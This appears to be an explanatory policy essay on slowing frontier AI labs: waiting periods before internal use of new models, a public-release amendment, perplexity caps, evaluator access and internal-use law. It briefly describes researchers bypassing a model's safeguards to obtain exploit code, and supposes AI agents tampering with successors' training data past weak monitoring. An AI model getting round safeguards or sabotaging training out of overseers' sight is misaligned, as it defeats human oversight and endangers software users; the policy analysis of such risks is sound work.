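In November, Amodei set out principles for a US law, including a *waiting period* between finishing a model and using it to improve later ones. The wait would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

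The simple gap model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose AI makes a lab's research 1.8 times as fast, and the lab's models improve by 25 points a year. With k at 0.04, using a model 14 days older would slow the lab's research by about 2%. A 60-day wait would slow it by about 9%, and a 90-day wait by about 14%.

A rival that buys public models already works with older ones, so a wait would do it little harm. If every leading lab had to wait 90 days and sold its models promptly, the labs' researchers and their customers would be using models of about the same age. The rule would narrow the gap between the leading labs and everyone else without changing the labs' positions relative to one another. Anthropic's voluntary wait is different because its closest competitors don't have to wait.

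The length of the wait also matters because new models now arrive so often. Anthropic's last two releases came 12 and 10 weeks after the ones before them. If it finished models at the same rate, its researchers would never use the newest one under a 90-day wait, and under a 60-day wait they would have it for only 10 to 24 days before the next was ready. A lab could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last.

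*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks Amodei's is too short. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That assumes the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

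Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group calculates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the training run starts late but with better methods. A competitor could still take the lead for those six weeks.

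Amodei and Lifland's group disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's group thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. It also prefers capping the computing power labs use for AI research over setting rules based on a model's capability.

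A wait that applied only to American labs would narrow their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls on chips, which are meant to widen it.

### Patel's amendment

If the only rule were a waiting period, a lab could keep a model in-house for three months and then use it for research without ever releasing it. Patel therefore proposes that a lab should be able to use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

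Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release is even less safe to use for building the next one. Some people think the labs' best models are already too dangerous to release because a determined user could trick them into helping with a biological weapon. Patel argues that if a lab's monitoring can't catch a model helping one user with a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a swarm of agents tampering with the training data of future models.

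This argument doesn't fully work, because the two dangers have different sources. Few lab employees will spend weeks trying to get a model to help them make a weapon, so a lab could reasonably trust its staff with a model that it couldn't safely give to millions of strangers. But Patel is right that poor monitoring is a problem both inside a lab and after a public release, and a release would expose some faults that a lab might miss.

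The amendment would narrow the gap for hospitals, software makers and most other customers, who would get each model before the lab could use it to build a better one. It would do less for rival AI companies, because Patel would allow the public version to refuse to help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, a lab could use Mythos for its research as long as Fable was on sale. The refusals are meant to stop foreign competitors from using the model while American labs wait, but an American startup that wanted to build a better model would face them too.

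A law would also have to define public release. Otherwise, a lab could technically comply by selling a model at an enormous price or by allowing each customer only ten questions a day.

### Limits on capability

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how capable their models may become. A lab would cross each limit only after its ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

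Pachocki would base the limits mainly on a model's *perplexity* after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely ones. Labs usually report its logarithm, called the *loss*. On OpenAI's private test, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the first models that solved open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

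*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If labs could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into that stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

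Kaplan's figures support the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point difference is more than a year of progress at the industry's earlier pace, and it all came after pretraining.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found a similar pattern. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed labs to work harder on everything other than perplexity.

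A cap on pretraining would hold back the leaders first, since followers could keep improving until they reached it. This would narrow the gap, but a company that hadn't signed the agreement could then overtake those that had. Labs would also have trouble checking on one another, because each measures loss on its own private code and the same score can mean different things at different companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay proposes an outside verifier.

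### Evaluators and the law on internal use

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Banking has a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Lifland's group supports the proposal, and a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

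Evaluators could measure the gap and so test Patel's prediction that it will widen, though they wouldn't change it directly. METR's work at Anthropic shows that giving evaluators access isn't enough to inform the public if the lab can remove the most informative evidence from the published report.

The law requires much less. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treated internal use as of January 2026.

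| Rules | Internal use | What companies report | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for itself | Detailed reports on models they market, but mostly a general safety framework for internal ones | The company decides which changes are large enough to need a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Quarterly summaries of internal use, and incidents within 15 days | Doesn't define key terms such as "extensively", and nobody independent checks the summaries |
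| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | Quarterly summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | Same as California's, with no protection for whistleblowers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Enforcement only when a company releases a system | Code, data and model parameters if regulators ask | Regulators have to know whom to ask |

Periodic reports don't suit internal models well. A public model has to stay fairly stable because customers build on it, but a lab can retrain an internal one every week and connect it to new systems. A quarterly summary could describe a model that the lab has already replaced. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work at the plant and see its monitoring data as it comes in.

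Rules that apply only on release can widen the gap. If a lab has to pass a strict test before it sells a model but not before it uses the model internally, it saves money and time by selling less. The proposed federal act is the clearest example of this flaw. Amodei's principles would avoid it by requiring a risk assessment before internal use too, and by letting the government block that use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

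### The access order of June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can cut off access to a model without a new law. An order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

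The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

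*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release on 26 June, the day the government let some US companies use Mythos 5 again. When the restrictions ended on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

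Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The settlement therefore made the public model slightly worse, but not Mythos 5 or whatever Anthropic used internally.

For two and a half weeks, the order widened the gap between Anthropic's American staff and almost everyone else, and it may also have lasting effects. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

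President Trump had also signed an executive order that month letting developers voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If a lab's staff use the model during that time, the review widens the internal-external gap. At the recent pace of about 27 points a year, 30 days amount to a little over two points. A review that ran at the same time as a waiting period wouldn't widen the gap.

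Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order didn't follow a transparent process based on technical facts. Altman said the process for limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wasn't "quite" the best one.

### Public computing and competition law

Governments could also help those who are behind. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time contributed by public agencies and companies.

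Public money goes much further when it pays for using models than for building them. At Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion could buy as little as 0.1 GW of data centre capacity, or 2% of what Anthropic expected to have by the end of 2026. No university could match a leading lab with that. The same $5 billion would let more than 33,000 researchers use AI for a year as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher does, at about $150,000 each.

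A public data centre can also run open-weight models when a lab or a government cuts off access, and the lab's safeguards can't block research on AI there. But it takes longer to build. Akimitsu notes that a new US power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

A European data centre would not make Europe independent either, because one company supplies about 86% of AI chips and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach much of this supply chain because the key companies and refineries are abroad or under state control. Governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead.

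Competition law could do more about the labs themselves. Authorities could examine hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, or try to make a lab license its methods, as AT&T had to license its patents in 1956. Compulsory licensing would narrow the gap considerably if it worked. But model use has a concentration score of only about 1,150, so an authority would struggle to show that one lab dominates, and US courts have generally been reluctant to make companies share what they have with competitors.

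The same laws can hinder safety agreements. Rivals that agree not to improve their products beyond a certain point may be breaking the rules against cartels, even if their reason is good. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between labs would be legally difficult and need government support.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Critics have long accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which here means asking for rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. The economic reasoning behind this charge is sound. If a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, that is about 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $47 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

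The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't working at the frontier. California's SB 53 does this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A university or a startup that builds on someone else's model falls far below these thresholds.

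These thresholds answer the charge for most companies, but not for those most likely to catch up. A challenger that gets near the frontier will exceed both thresholds while it is still much smaller than the leaders. The computing threshold will also cover more developers every year as chips get cheaper, unless lawmakers raise it. A duty that grows with the size of the company would be fairer to a challenger than one that costs every company the same.

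Amodei's position on state laws makes this problem harder. According to Lotz, Amodei wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Both positions would make the leading labs more accountable. But following many different state laws takes lawyers, and a small challenger can afford fewer of them than Anthropic can.

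Waiting periods are harder to explain as self-protection, because they restrict the lab with the best internal model most and don't affect a company without a frontier model. If Anthropic wanted to protect its lead, it would do better to ask for expensive tests before release and no limits on what it does in-house.
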